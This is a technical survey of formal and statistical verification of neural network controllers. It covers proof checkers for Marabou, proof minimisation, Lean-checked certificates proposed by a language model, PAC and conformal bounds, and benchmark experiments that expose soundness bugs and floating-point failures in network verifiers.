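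In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) proved parts of the checker correct. Applied to the example above, their theorems establish that

- a Farkas vector with a negative total really does rule out every solution
- the two branches of a ReLU split leave out no case
- each of the eight rules for bound lemmas is valid.

They did not prove the theorem a user would most want, that the query has no counterexample whenever the program accepts a proof. They describe the three results as steps towards it and leave the rest to future work. "Certified" in the title therefore refers to the core of the checker. Users still have to trust the code that walks through the tree and passes bounds from one node to the next.

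The 2024 evaluation used 90 queries about a small controller for robot navigation. Both checkers accepted all 90 proofs. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra version about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make theorems easier to prove. They expect to improve the speed, but checking such a proof exactly currently takes far longer than finding it.

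### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it derives it, even if no leaf needs it. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove the unnecessary lemmas in two stages. Starting from each leaf, their program traces the lemmas used in the contradiction, then the lemmas those depend on, and marks the rest for deletion.

The second stage uses slack to remove lemmas the proof doesn't need. Suppose the claim about the small controller were only that u + 2x is below 1.2. In case A, 2f₂ − s would then be at most −1.2 with the lemma f₂ ≤ 0, and at most −0.2 with the original bound f₂ ≤ 0.5. Both are negative, so the second stage could remove the lemma. For the actual claim, the original bound gives an upper limit of +0.9, which isn't negative, so the proof needs the lemma.

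They tested this on six sets of benchmarks. Four are shown here, with the variant of the method that uses the whole proof to choose which lemmas to try removing first. The times are averages per query.

| Benchmark | ReLU units per network | Vectors in the proof | Checking time (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
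| CERSYVE, certificates for control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 | 87 → 105 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66 → 8 | 266 → 288 |
| CORA, image classifiers | 1,750 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | 1,278 → 1,406 |

Across all six, proofs shrank by 37% to 82% and checking time fell by about 30% to 88%. Verification took 7% to 20% longer on five of the six and slightly less time on the other. The checking times are all for the C++ checker; Isac and colleagues have not yet measured the effect on the Imandra version, where a reduction would help most.

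Memory was the more serious obstacle. Without minimisation, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries exhausted 16 gigabytes. Tracing dependencies alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of completed proofs from 82 to 107, although 29 queries now reached the five-hour time limit.

CERSYVE is the set closest to certified control, because its networks serve as certificates. It has only 12 queries, six of which have no counterexample. Marabou produced proofs for five of these six and ran out of memory on the sixth with every method, under a 2-gigabyte limit. This shows that a neural certificate can come with a proof that someone else can check, but five proofs for networks with fewer than 200 ReLUs are little evidence that this works for larger networks.

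The approach also covers only part of what current verifiers do. It works for piecewise-linear networks, so the x³ in the small system's plant would again need straight-line bounds and a separate proof that they are valid. The Farkas vectors come from Marabou's own simplex solver, so a run like Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft verification, which also used Gurobi, would not produce them automatically. Isac and colleagues leave the straight-line enclosures used by tools such as α,β-CROWN to future work because each enclosure would need its own proof.

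### Proofs about the whole loop

A Farkas proof establishes an inequality about a network. Concluding that the spacecraft docks or that the robot avoids the wall also requires a theorem that connects the inequality to trajectories. That theorem is usually proved on paper, and the proof checker does not verify it.

Differential dynamic logic makes it possible to state and prove the whole claim formally. It is a logic for programs that can contain differential equations. For the small system one can write

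x² ≤ 0.81 → [x' = x + x³ + π(x)] x² ≤ 0.81,

where the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula says that a state that starts within 0.9 of the target never gets further away than that. In a theorem prover for this logic, such as KeYmaera X, the user can reduce the formula to a condition on individual states, here that x² decreases wherever x² = 0.81.

A trained network makes such a proof unwieldy because π(x) may contain thousands of weights, so it is practical to divide the proof. The theorem prover handles the plant and shows that the loop is safe for any controller whose commands meet a stated condition. A network verifier then shows that the trained network meets that condition. At x = 0.9, the uncontrolled part of the plant, x + x³, equals 1.629, so u must be below −1.629 there and above 1.629 at x = −0.9. The small controller meets both bounds, returning −1.8 and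 1.8.

This division is especially convenient when engineers retrain the controller. If the weights change from −2 to −1.9, the command at x = 0.9 becomes −1.71 and the network still passes. It fails with weights of −1.8, which already made V' positive at this state. In both cases the proof about the plant remains valid, and engineers only have to rerun the query about the network. A digital controller, which updates its command at intervals, needs a stricter condition that allows for what the plant does between updates. The theorem prover takes the network verifier's answer as a premise, so if that answer is "unsat" without a proof, the complete argument is only as reliable as the verifier.

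### Certificates proposed by a language model

In LLM2Cert, Cao and colleagues had a language model propose certificates for 105 problems. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove, for each of four tasks (stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety), that if a function satisfies the certificate inequalities, the system's trajectories have the corresponding property. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small program at its core, confirms every step.

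LLM2Cert must still establish the conditions for each proposed function. It first tests the function on sample states and rejects it if any condition fails. It then sends most of the remaining conditions to SMT solvers, with 30 seconds for each. Conditions that the solvers can't express or fail to settle go to a language model that writes Lean proofs. The model can write only the body of the proof, not the statement, and the system rejects proofs that contain placeholders or additional axioms. If Lean returns an error, the model revises the proof and tries again. Because Lean's kernel checks every proof, a poor language model can slow the process but can't get a false theorem accepted.

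One of their examples has two state variables:

x₁' = x₂ + u₀
x₂' = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²) and the barrier function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², where W ≥ 0 marks the safe side. SMT solvers confirmed that the commands stay between −1 and 1, that W is at least 0 at every starting state, and that W is negative throughout the unsafe disc.

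The last condition, that W increases wherever W = 0, was harder. Z3 and Yices don't support the cosine, dReal requires finite bounds on the variables, and cvc5 ran out of time. The Lean proof succeeded on the third attempt. On the circle where W = 0, the rate of change is

W' = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (−1.4 + 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the unit circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so the first two terms add up to at least 1, the third is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative. W' is therefore at least 0.3. An engineer can follow this argument on paper, but can rarely do the same with a solver's search. Lean may not have been necessary here, because every point on the circle has both coordinates between −1 and 1. Someone could have added those bounds without changing the condition, and dReal might then have settled it.

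The final guarantee for this example depends on three "unsat" results from solvers and one Lean proof. Lean checks the general theorem and the conditions that the system sends to it, but LLM2Cert accepts the solvers' results unchecked. Cao and colleagues use the phrase "machine-checkable formal guarantees", which is accurate only if one also trusts the solvers. Having the solvers produce proofs for Lean to check would remove much of the need for that trust, but would take some extra time.

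LLM2Cert produced verified certificates for 81 of the benchmark's 105 problems (77.1%). A single proposal per problem, without feedback, succeeded for 60%. The problems are more varied than those in most earlier test sets. Cao and colleagues collected 233 entries from the literature, removed duplicates and close variants to leave 80, and added 25 of their own, many of them higher-dimensional. Even so, only 25 of the 105 problems have five or more state variables.

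These success rates are not evidence about trained controllers. In the example, the controller and the certificate are each a one-line formula, so a language model can write a readable proof. Nobody could write such a proof for the spacecraft's controller and certificate, which have roughly 1,700 weights and biases. For networks of that kind, the proof has to come from a program like Marabou.

### What still has to be trusted

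The three arrangements leave different things in the trusted base.

| Part of the argument | Marabou with the C++ checker | Marabou with the Imandra checker | LLM2Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the proof | checked | checked | checked in Lean, trusted where an SMT solver answered |
| Arithmetic of the checker | floating point | exact | exact in Lean |
| Code of the checker | trusted | core proven, rest trusted | Lean kernel trusted |
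| Step from inequalities to trajectories | outside the proof | outside the proof | proven in Lean |
| Formal versions of controller and plant | trusted | trusted | trusted |

The last row worries me most because better checkers do nothing to improve it. Suppose someone enters the small plant with one wrong sign, as x' = x − x³ + u. V' is then −2x²(1 + x²), which is negative everywhere except at the target. Lean's kernel would accept a proof that every starting state converges to 0, and this would be true of the equation as entered, but the real system blows up when it starts at x = 1.01.

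Similar mistakes can occur when the network is translated. A conversion program may round the weights, drop a layer that rescales the inputs, or reorder the inputs. Before relying on the proof, someone should run the original controller and its formal version on the same inputs and compare the commands, and also simulate the original plant from states near the edge of the certified region. A simulation from x = 1.05 would expose the wrong sign immediately. Such tests can't prove that the translation is correct, but translation errors tend to affect many states, so even a few tests have a good chance of finding them.

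Even when the translation is correct, the network that runs differs from the mathematical one. Isac and colleagues point out that current verifiers assume an ideal implementation of the network, whereas a processor rounds at every step. An exact checker doesn't remove this difference, because it checks a proof about the ideal network.

Machine-checked proofs are practical today for piecewise-linear networks with a few hundred ReLUs, provided one accepts the C++ checker. Results for larger networks are mixed. On the CORA networks, which have 1,750 units, Marabou ran 189 queries with a limit of five hours each. It completed 107 proofs without minimisation and 119 with the variant in the table. Those queries concern small changes to a single image, a much narrower question than whether V decreases over an entire region of states. The practical limit is even lower with exact arithmetic, judging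 by the 106-second test, in which the robot controller had only 32 ReLUs.

The 2022 experiment already used a compromise, in which the fast checker handled almost all of the 1.46 million leaves and a slower, more precise solver handled the 77 that failed. Such a solver could also recheck leaves that pass by a very small margin, where rounding in the fast checker is most likely to matter.

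## Guarantees that rest on sampled trajectories

For some plants, such as a car sliding on its tyres, engineers may have no reliable equations to give a verifier, or only a simulator too complicated for a solver. They can still run the closed loop many times and count the failures. If they draw the runs at random from a known distribution, the count gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

### A thousand runs without a failure

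Suppose a tester draws 1,000 starting states independently, runs the closed loop from each, and sees no failures. If each run fails with probability e, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when e = 0.3%. So either the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or the test produced a result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

This is the simplest case of the holdout method, which Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare with two other methods. The theorem assumes that the design was final before the test and that the M test runs are independent draws from one distribution, the same one that future runs will come from. Let k be the number of failures, and let ε be the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have probability β. Then, with probability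 at least 1 − β over the draw of the test runs, the true failure rate is at most ε. For k = 0 the formula is

ε = 1 − β^(1/M),

which gives 0.299% for 1,000 runs and β = 0.05. A single failure would raise the bound to 0.47%.

ε limits the probability that a new run fails, while β limits the probability that the sampled runs happened to include so few failures that this bound is false. A test with no failures needs about ln(1/β)/ε runs, so reducing ε takes many more runs than reducing β by the same factor. Raising the confidence, 1 − β, from 95% to 99.99999999% takes only 7.7 times as many runs. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, even at 95% confidence, takes about three billion runs, or 95 years at one second per run. A thousand simulators working in parallel could finish in five weeks, but the bound would then apply to the simulator and not to the physical system.

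A guarantee can therefore be modest even when its confidence is very high. Wang and colleagues tested learned safety certificates for a model racing car on two-second simulations from a million starting states. The confidence is 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, but ε is 1%, and the formula would still give 1% if about 0.9% of the runs had failed. The certified regions covered 21% to 51% of the drivable region on average, depending on the method.

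### The same distribution

The small system from earlier diverges from any starting state with magnitude above 1. With starting states drawn evenly between −1.001 and 1.001, it fails in 0.1% of runs, so a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate is correct. If an operator draws starting states evenly between −1.1 and 1.1, it fails in 9% of runs, and if the operator always starts it at 1.0005, it fails every time. The bound limits only the average failure rate over the tester's distribution and guarantees nothing about any particular starting state.

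Logged runs cannot certify a region that the data-collecting policy never visits, however many runs are collected. *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (2026), which concerns the memory of recurrent networks, includes a proof of this. Two systems can behave identically wherever the policy goes and differ elsewhere, so they produce the same data and no statistic computed from it can distinguish them.

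A thousand consecutive measurements from one long run do not count as a thousand independent samples, because neighbouring measurements resemble each other. The usual remedy is to cut the record into nearly independent blocks and count each block as one sample. Retraining changes the distribution of trajectories, so the new controller needs a bound based on new samples. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) accordingly defines a separate trajectory distribution for the policy at each training step.

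### Letting the data set the limit

Split conformal prediction uses the data to choose a limit, whereas the holdout method tests a limit that someone has already chosen. The engineer gives every run a score, such as its largest tracking error, picks an error rate α, and collects K calibration runs. The limit is the calibration score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (K + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − α, because it is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 ranks.

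With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest score. This limit gives 95% coverage only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For continuous scores, 44% of such sets give a limit that covers less than 95% of future runs, and one set in 40 gives a limit that covers less than 90%. A claim about the set actually drawn therefore also needs a β. Dietrich and colleagues calculate that at β = 10⁻⁹, 1,047 runs bring the coverage within five percentage points of 95%, and 72,347 bring it within half a point.

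The scenario approach goes further and uses the same runs to design something and to guarantee it. The designer chooses d parameters to minimise some cost, for example the size of a predicted reachable set, subject to one constraint per sampled run. The theorem assumes N independent samples and constraints that are convex in the parameters. If

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

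where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples, then with probability at least 1 − β a new run violates the design with probability at most ε. Intuitively, at most d of the samples determine the solution, and the rest act as a test. With one parameter the formula is the same as for a clean holdout test, so 1,000 runs give 0.3% at 95% confidence. With five parameters they give 0.9%.

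These methods are closely related. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) show in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* that ranking conformal scores amounts to solving a scenario problem with one parameter and some discarded constraints. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method or the scenario approach for bounds with both ε and β, because conformal prediction needs more data to produce them.

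### Certificates learned from runs

The scenario theorem doesn't apply directly to neural certificates because they are not convex in their weights. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) avoids this problem with simpler barrier functions, which are weighted sums of fixed terms, and samples only the disturbances. This needs fewer samples than a more general bound that also covers other barrier functions. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends the idea to unlimited time. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) instead trains a neural certificate by any method and then refits some of its parameters with a linear program, which is convex.

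*Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) does not assume convexity. Its algorithm tracks a compression set, a subset of the sampled trajectories that would have led it to the same certificate. A smaller subset leaves more trajectories to serve as a test, which makes the bound smaller. The theorem assumes independent trajectories and two conditions on how the compression set changes when samples are added. The algorithm satisfies both conditions.

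They used 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵, and averaged the results over five repetitions. For comparison, they also bounded the failure rate without a certificate, by checking whether each trajectory satisfied the property.

| Task | Bound with certificate | Bound from direct check | Time with certificate | Time for direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 2 state variables | 2.6% | 1.8% | 4.6 hours | 2.5 s |
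| Avoid unsafe states, 2 variables | 5.2% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours | 7 s |
| Reach while avoiding, 2 variables | 3.7% | 1.8% | 5.6 hours | 7 s |
| Avoid unsafe states, 8 variables | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Avoid an enlarged unsafe set, 2 variables | 38.8% | 4.2% | 5.0 hours | 3.2 s |

In the last row, a measured 1.1% of trajectories enter the unsafe set. The algorithm can find a certificate only by discarding difficult trajectories, and each discarded trajectory enlarges the compression set.

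Someone who only wants to know how often the system fails is better off without the certificate. Even the direct figures are cautious, since the holdout formula gives 1.1% for 1,000 clean runs at the same β. Rickard and colleagues want certificates mainly as a step towards designing controllers. The theorem also requires V to have the right sign throughout the starting and unsafe sets, but the program checks this only on a dense grid of points and does not bound V between them.

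Rickard and colleagues also compared their method with one that Nejati and colleagues published in 2023, which aims to show with a stated confidence that every trajectory is safe. On a motor with two state variables, the 2023 method needed 257,149 samples for 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000, but their weaker conclusion allows 1% of trajectories to fail. The 2023 method also requires a known Lipschitz constant, as the grid check did, and it scales badly. On a system with four variables, it guaranteed a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰.

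### An audit of a controller that learns by repetition

Wu, Cao and Cao (2026), in *Input-to-State Stability Certification via Projection Residuals for Koopman Learning Control*, combine sampled runs with a deterministic theorem. They consider machines that repeat one task, such as a robot tracing the same path, and adjust their commands after each trial. The controller predicts the effect of an adjustment with a Koopman model, a linear model in transformed coordinates that they fit to data. The theorem bounds the tracking error after k trials by

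λᵏ · (initial error) + w/(1 − λ), with λ < 1.

This is a form of input-to-state stability. The initial error decays, and persistent disturbances leave the error inside a band whose width is proportional to their total size w.

Only one part of w comes from conformal prediction: the limit on the largest prediction error in an episode of up to 35 trials. Wu and colleagues chose this limit for a 4% risk, using 120,000 simulated calibration episodes for each of three systems, with the controller frozen. The other parts of w allow for errors in the fitted model, changed conditions, numerical error and disturbances.

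| System | Conformal part | Model and reset margins | Other allowances | Total w | Certified band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 0.330 | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.588 | 1.110 |
| Oscillator with cubic damping | 0.209 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.412 | 0.778 |
| Nonlinear servo | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.758 |

The sampled episodes account for just over half of w in the first two systems and just over a quarter in the third. The 120,000 episodes do not support the rest of w, and its risks add to the 4%. The audit is useful partly because it lists these terms separately. It also rejects one design whose commands affect the output too weakly, a defect that prediction error alone may not reveal.

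Wu and colleagues state that the conformal part of the guarantee no longer holds if the reset procedure, disturbances, actuator limits or task change. Their sample is also too large to collect on a physical machine, since 120,000 episodes of 35 trials are 4.2 million repetitions of the task. A 4% risk requires at least 24 episodes, or 840 repetitions. With 24 episodes, the limit is the worst of the 24 scores, and about 8% of such calibration sets would give a limit that covers less than 90% of future episodes.

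### Reproducing a bound

An outsider can check a Lyapunov function from its file, but can't tell from a record of 1,000 successful runs whether the tester deleted the failed ones. Wu and colleagues' public archive makes it easier to rerun the published code with the same random seeds. Doing so confirms the arithmetic, but testing the bound requires new runs.

New runs will usually give a different bound. If the small system fails in 0.1% of runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of no failures (bound 0.30%), a 37% chance of one (0.47%) and an 18% chance of two (0.63%). All three bounds are correct, and none contradicts the others. But eight failures in a second test of 1,000 runs would cast serious doubt on a claimed rate below 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time.

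This comparison makes sense only if both testers follow the same protocol, so the first one has to fix and publish the sampling distribution, the definition of failure and the stopping rule. The stopping rule is the easiest to overlook. If a system fails in 0.5% of runs and a tester restarts the count after every failure, the tester will get 1,000 clean runs in a row after about 30,000 runs on average, and could report them as evidence for a failure rate below 0.3%.

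*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) is a good example of careful counting. It certifies how many steps ahead a learned simulator's predictions are reliable. The researchers excluded unstable test cases by rules they set before looking at violations, which left 50 of 75. None of the 50 violated the certificate, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 5.8%. Counting 86 successful checks at a finer level would have given 3.4%, but the researchers didn't use them for the bound because checks from the same case are not independent. The 5.8% bound applies only to cases that would pass the same exclusion rules.

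Choosing which certificate to publish after seeing the results can be as harmful as a bad stopping rule. Suppose a team tests ten controllers on 1,000 fresh runs each, and every controller has a 0.3% failure rate. Each has a 5% chance of completing its runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 40%. If the team publishes that one, its stated 95% confidence is wrong. Testing all ten on the same starting states doesn't help unless they also fail from the same states. The team can correct for the selection by testing the chosen controller again on new runs, or by dividing β by ten from the beginning, which raises the bound for a test without failures only from 0.30% to 0.53%.

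The procedure published by Wu and colleagues tries candidate designs in turn, computes a band for each from the calibration episodes, and moves on if the band is too wide. It freezes each design before calibration, but the calibration results still influence which design it certifies, and the stated risk accounts for only one candidate. The effect on their results is probably small, because both rejected designs in their log failed earlier tests that don't use the calibration episodes, and with 120,000 episodes the coverage hardly varies from one calibration set to another.

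A related error is possible in conformal prediction, because the engineer must choose α before seeing the scores. Dietrich and colleagues report that Lin and Bansal, in a 2024 paper, wrongly derived α from the observed number of failures. A valid correction divides β by K + 1 to allow for every possible number of failures. In their experiment with 1,500 test runs, the average bound was 2.80% with this correction, compared with 2.26% with the holdout method.

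A bound can also allow for all possible choices at once. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives such a bound for systems with finitely many states. It holds for every candidate model, including models fitted to the audit data, because it limits how far the observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities, and that distance doesn't depend on the model. The bound requires many samples. For 100 states and four actions, 1,000 samples of each of the 400 state-action pairs still leave a possible error of 0.2 in the probability of an event, at 95% confidence. Reducing this to 0.01 would take about 160 million samples in total.

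### Whether such a guarantee is "formal"

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents conformal methods as formal verification with "practical safety guarantees". There is a reasonable case for this. The theorems are as rigorous as those about Lyapunov functions, and both kinds rest on an assumption about the world. Lyapunov theorems assume that the plant obeys its equations, and conformal theorems assume that future runs resemble the sampled ones. Sampling can also catch errors that a proof cannot. In the earlier example, Lean's kernel did not detect a wrong sign in the plant equation, but 1,000 runs of the real system from starts between −1.1 and 1.1 would produce about 90 failures.

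However, a deterministic certificate rules out every counterexample in its region when its premises hold, while a statistical one can be valid even when a counterexample is known, as with the small system at 1.0005. *Training with Hard Constraints* acknowledges that its sampled guarantee is weaker than its deterministic one because a set of violating states may remain. *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2026) states that a violation rate of zero on finite samples "is not a proof".

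"Formal" fairly describes the derivation, but readers are likely to apply it to the safety of the machine. In Rickard and colleagues' last example, the bound holds with 99.999% confidence but allows more than a third of trajectories to fail. "Formally verified with 99.999% confidence" would be defensible as a description of the theorem but badly misleading about the system. An engineer could act on a fuller statement, such as "at most 38.8% of runs from this distribution fail, with 99.999% confidence".

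## Experiments that test whether verifiers are right

A deterministic certificate rules out every counterexample in its region only if the verifier was right to accept it. Researchers test verifiers by giving them false claims and counting how many they report as "verified". Some of the wrong answers they have found come from programming mistakes, and others come from rounding, because a proof is about real numbers and a computer can represent only a finite set of them.

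### Sums that depend on their order

Single precision has no number between 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218. A processor that adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format normally rounds the result back to 16,777,216, so the order of a sum can matter:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

With real numbers both sums are 1. Double precision also gives 1 both times, but the same rounding error occurs if 2²⁴ is replaced with 2⁵³.

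Each unit of a network adds up many products, and the programmer seldom chooses the order. A graphics processor adds parts of the sum in parallel, and the order can vary with the software library, the hardware and the number of inputs processed at once. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations up to a tolerance, notes that as a result, networks with valid real-number proofs can fail when they run, and the same software can give different results from one run to the next. The differences are usually tiny, so in an ordinary network they matter only where the proven inequality barely holds.

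Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs on which a network violates a property that a verifier has certified. They trained two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and checked their robustness with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. A classifier is robust on an image if no image within a small distance of it receives a different label. Jia and Rinard darkened each test image until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust, then searched near the decision boundary for an image that the running network labels differently.

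They tested 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing the same network, and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of those 82. The search succeeded every time the running network's margin at the starting image was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and never when it was above 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, computes looser bounds, which kept it from giving wrong answers in this experiment. It verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard did get a wrong answer from CROWN, but only by designing a network for that purpose.

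### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness that are often conflated. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as a function on real numbers. It is practically sound if everything it proves is true of every output the running network can produce, in its actual number format and with any order of addition its hardware and software might use.

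Many verifiers already allow for their own rounding by using interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216, this gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results that a machine could return. For (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1, no rounding occurs, so the interval contains only 1 and excludes the 0 that a machine could return. Both intervals contain the true value, 1, so the calculation is theoretically sound in either order.

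Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, interval arithmetic covers the machine's output if it follows the machine's order of addition. They also prove that if the machine may use any order, there are always sums for which some order in the verifier misses a possible output. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help either, since it would return 1 for the example above and the machine might still return 0.

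The experiment used a digit classifier with added parts that react to the number format or to the order of addition. The modified networks classify 98.11% of test images correctly under most conditions, but only 0.11% under the conditions that trigger the added parts. The experiment ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. It also tested the networks with eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono.

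| Network | Where the altered behaviour appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order-sensitive, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order-sensitive, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Format-sensitive | in a format other than the verifier's | 10 of 10 |

Running one of these networks in PyTorch on a graphics processor with ten images at a time instead of one raised its accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. Four configurations did detect the altered behaviour of the harder network, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since those methods do not guarantee detection.

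No configuration was practically sound, but these networks were deliberately designed, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinarily trained network. The hardest network's altered behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments. For the two harder order-sensitive networks, the verifiers were not wrong about the real-number function, because exact arithmetic does not trigger the altered behaviour. The experiment matters most to a buyer who relies on the verifier to expose anything hidden in a controller from an untrusted supplier.

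### Planted counterexamples

A bug can also make a verifier wrong about the real-number function. Such errors are hard to notice on difficult problems, because other tools may fail to find a counterexample even when one exists. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, Marabou returned "verified" for every instance of a benchmark built on vision transformers. No other entrant could refute this, and the error was discovered only later.

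Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *SoundnessBench* by building networks with known counterexamples. They choose a random input and a point near the edge of the box of permitted changes around it. They then train the network to give the wrong label at that point, by a small margin, and the right label wherever a gradient search looks for errors. These goals conflict, and training against only the latest search results produced no hidden counterexamples, so they trained against the results of the last 300 rounds.

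Each planted counterexample was then attacked with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 gradient steps and with a second set of attack methods. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples. The counterexamples lie very close to the decision boundary. For one network, where each input may change by up to 0.5, their average distance from the boundary was 0.00026. The benchmark has 26 small networks and also includes 260 ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every claim is false.

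Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per instance. These are the false "verified" results, worked out from the percentages they report:

- α,β-CROWN: 10 of 206 when it splits the problem by the modes of the units, 7 when it splits the input box
- NeuralSAT: 10 and 4 of 206 in the same two settings
- Marabou, 2023 version: 29 of 206
- Marabou, 2024 version, and PyRAT: none of 186, as neither supports vision transformers

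The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library that the two verifiers use to compute bounds. Its method for average-pooling layers, which replace patches of an image with their averages, was valid only when neighbouring patches neither overlapped nor left gaps. In other cases, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. The library's developers have since fixed this, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. Before then, anyone who checked one verifier's wrong result with the other would have found that the two agreed. Repeating the run would not have exposed the error either, since on one network α,β-CROWN, when splitting by modes, returned the same false answers with all five random seeds.

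Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, but its developers suspect the way it uses the solver Gurobi. The proofs that Isac and colleagues added to Marabou could not have exposed these errors, because the proofs cover only piecewise-linear networks and the errors occurred on networks with tanh units and on vision transformers.

Finding no false "verified" results is weak evidence that a verifier is right if it verifies few instances. On the average-pooling networks, PyRAT and both versions of Marabou returned no false "verified" results, but they also verified none of the ordinary instances.

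### Testing the benchmark with artificial bugs

Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test whether their benchmark would detect them. One kind of bug shrinks the input box and all intermediate bounds by a chosen fraction. The benchmark first detected it when the fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and verifier. Another kind discards a random share of the pieces each time the verifier splits the problem. The first false "verified" result appeared when that share reached 38% to 45%.

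The thresholds are very high, although Zhou and colleagues present this as a success. A verifier that discarded one piece in ten would have passed on all four networks they used, and so would one with bounds 20% too narrow. This is probably because the instances are hard. The planted points sit in the outer 2% of the box, so shrinking the box even slightly leaves them outside, but the verifier still has to complete a proof for the rest within 100 seconds. A slightly broken verifier runs out of time, as a correct one would. The benchmark is therefore good at finding gross errors, such as a layer with the wrong formula, but tends to miss slight ones.

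### A certifier that underestimated

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found subtler bugs when they set out to replace a program that Leino and colleagues had published in 2021. That program uses a Lipschitz constant, L, to certify individual outputs. If the gap between the highest score and another score can shrink by at most L per unit of change in the input, the label is safe against any change smaller than the gap divided by L. A value of L that is too small therefore produces false certificates.

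Tobler and colleagues found two bugs and a rounding problem:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds 10⁻⁹ to a length at every step of its calculation of L. In layers with very small weights this makes L too small.
- If all the scores are equal, the program certifies the output against changes of any size, although the label is then as uncertain as it can be.
- With weights of around 10⁻³⁸, rounding turns L into zero, and the program certifies everything.

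To show the effect of the added 10⁻⁹, Tobler and colleagues rescaled two layers of an ordinary digit classifier in opposite directions, which leaves the function it computes unchanged. The program then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust, but the researchers constructed counterexamples for 8,682 of those certified images.

The underlying method was also unsuitable because it approaches the true constant from below, so even a flawless implementation would not guarantee an upper bound. Normal use would not have revealed any of these problems. For a digit classifier trained for robustness with Leino and colleagues' own method, the old program certified 95.76% of test images and the replacement certified 95.74%.

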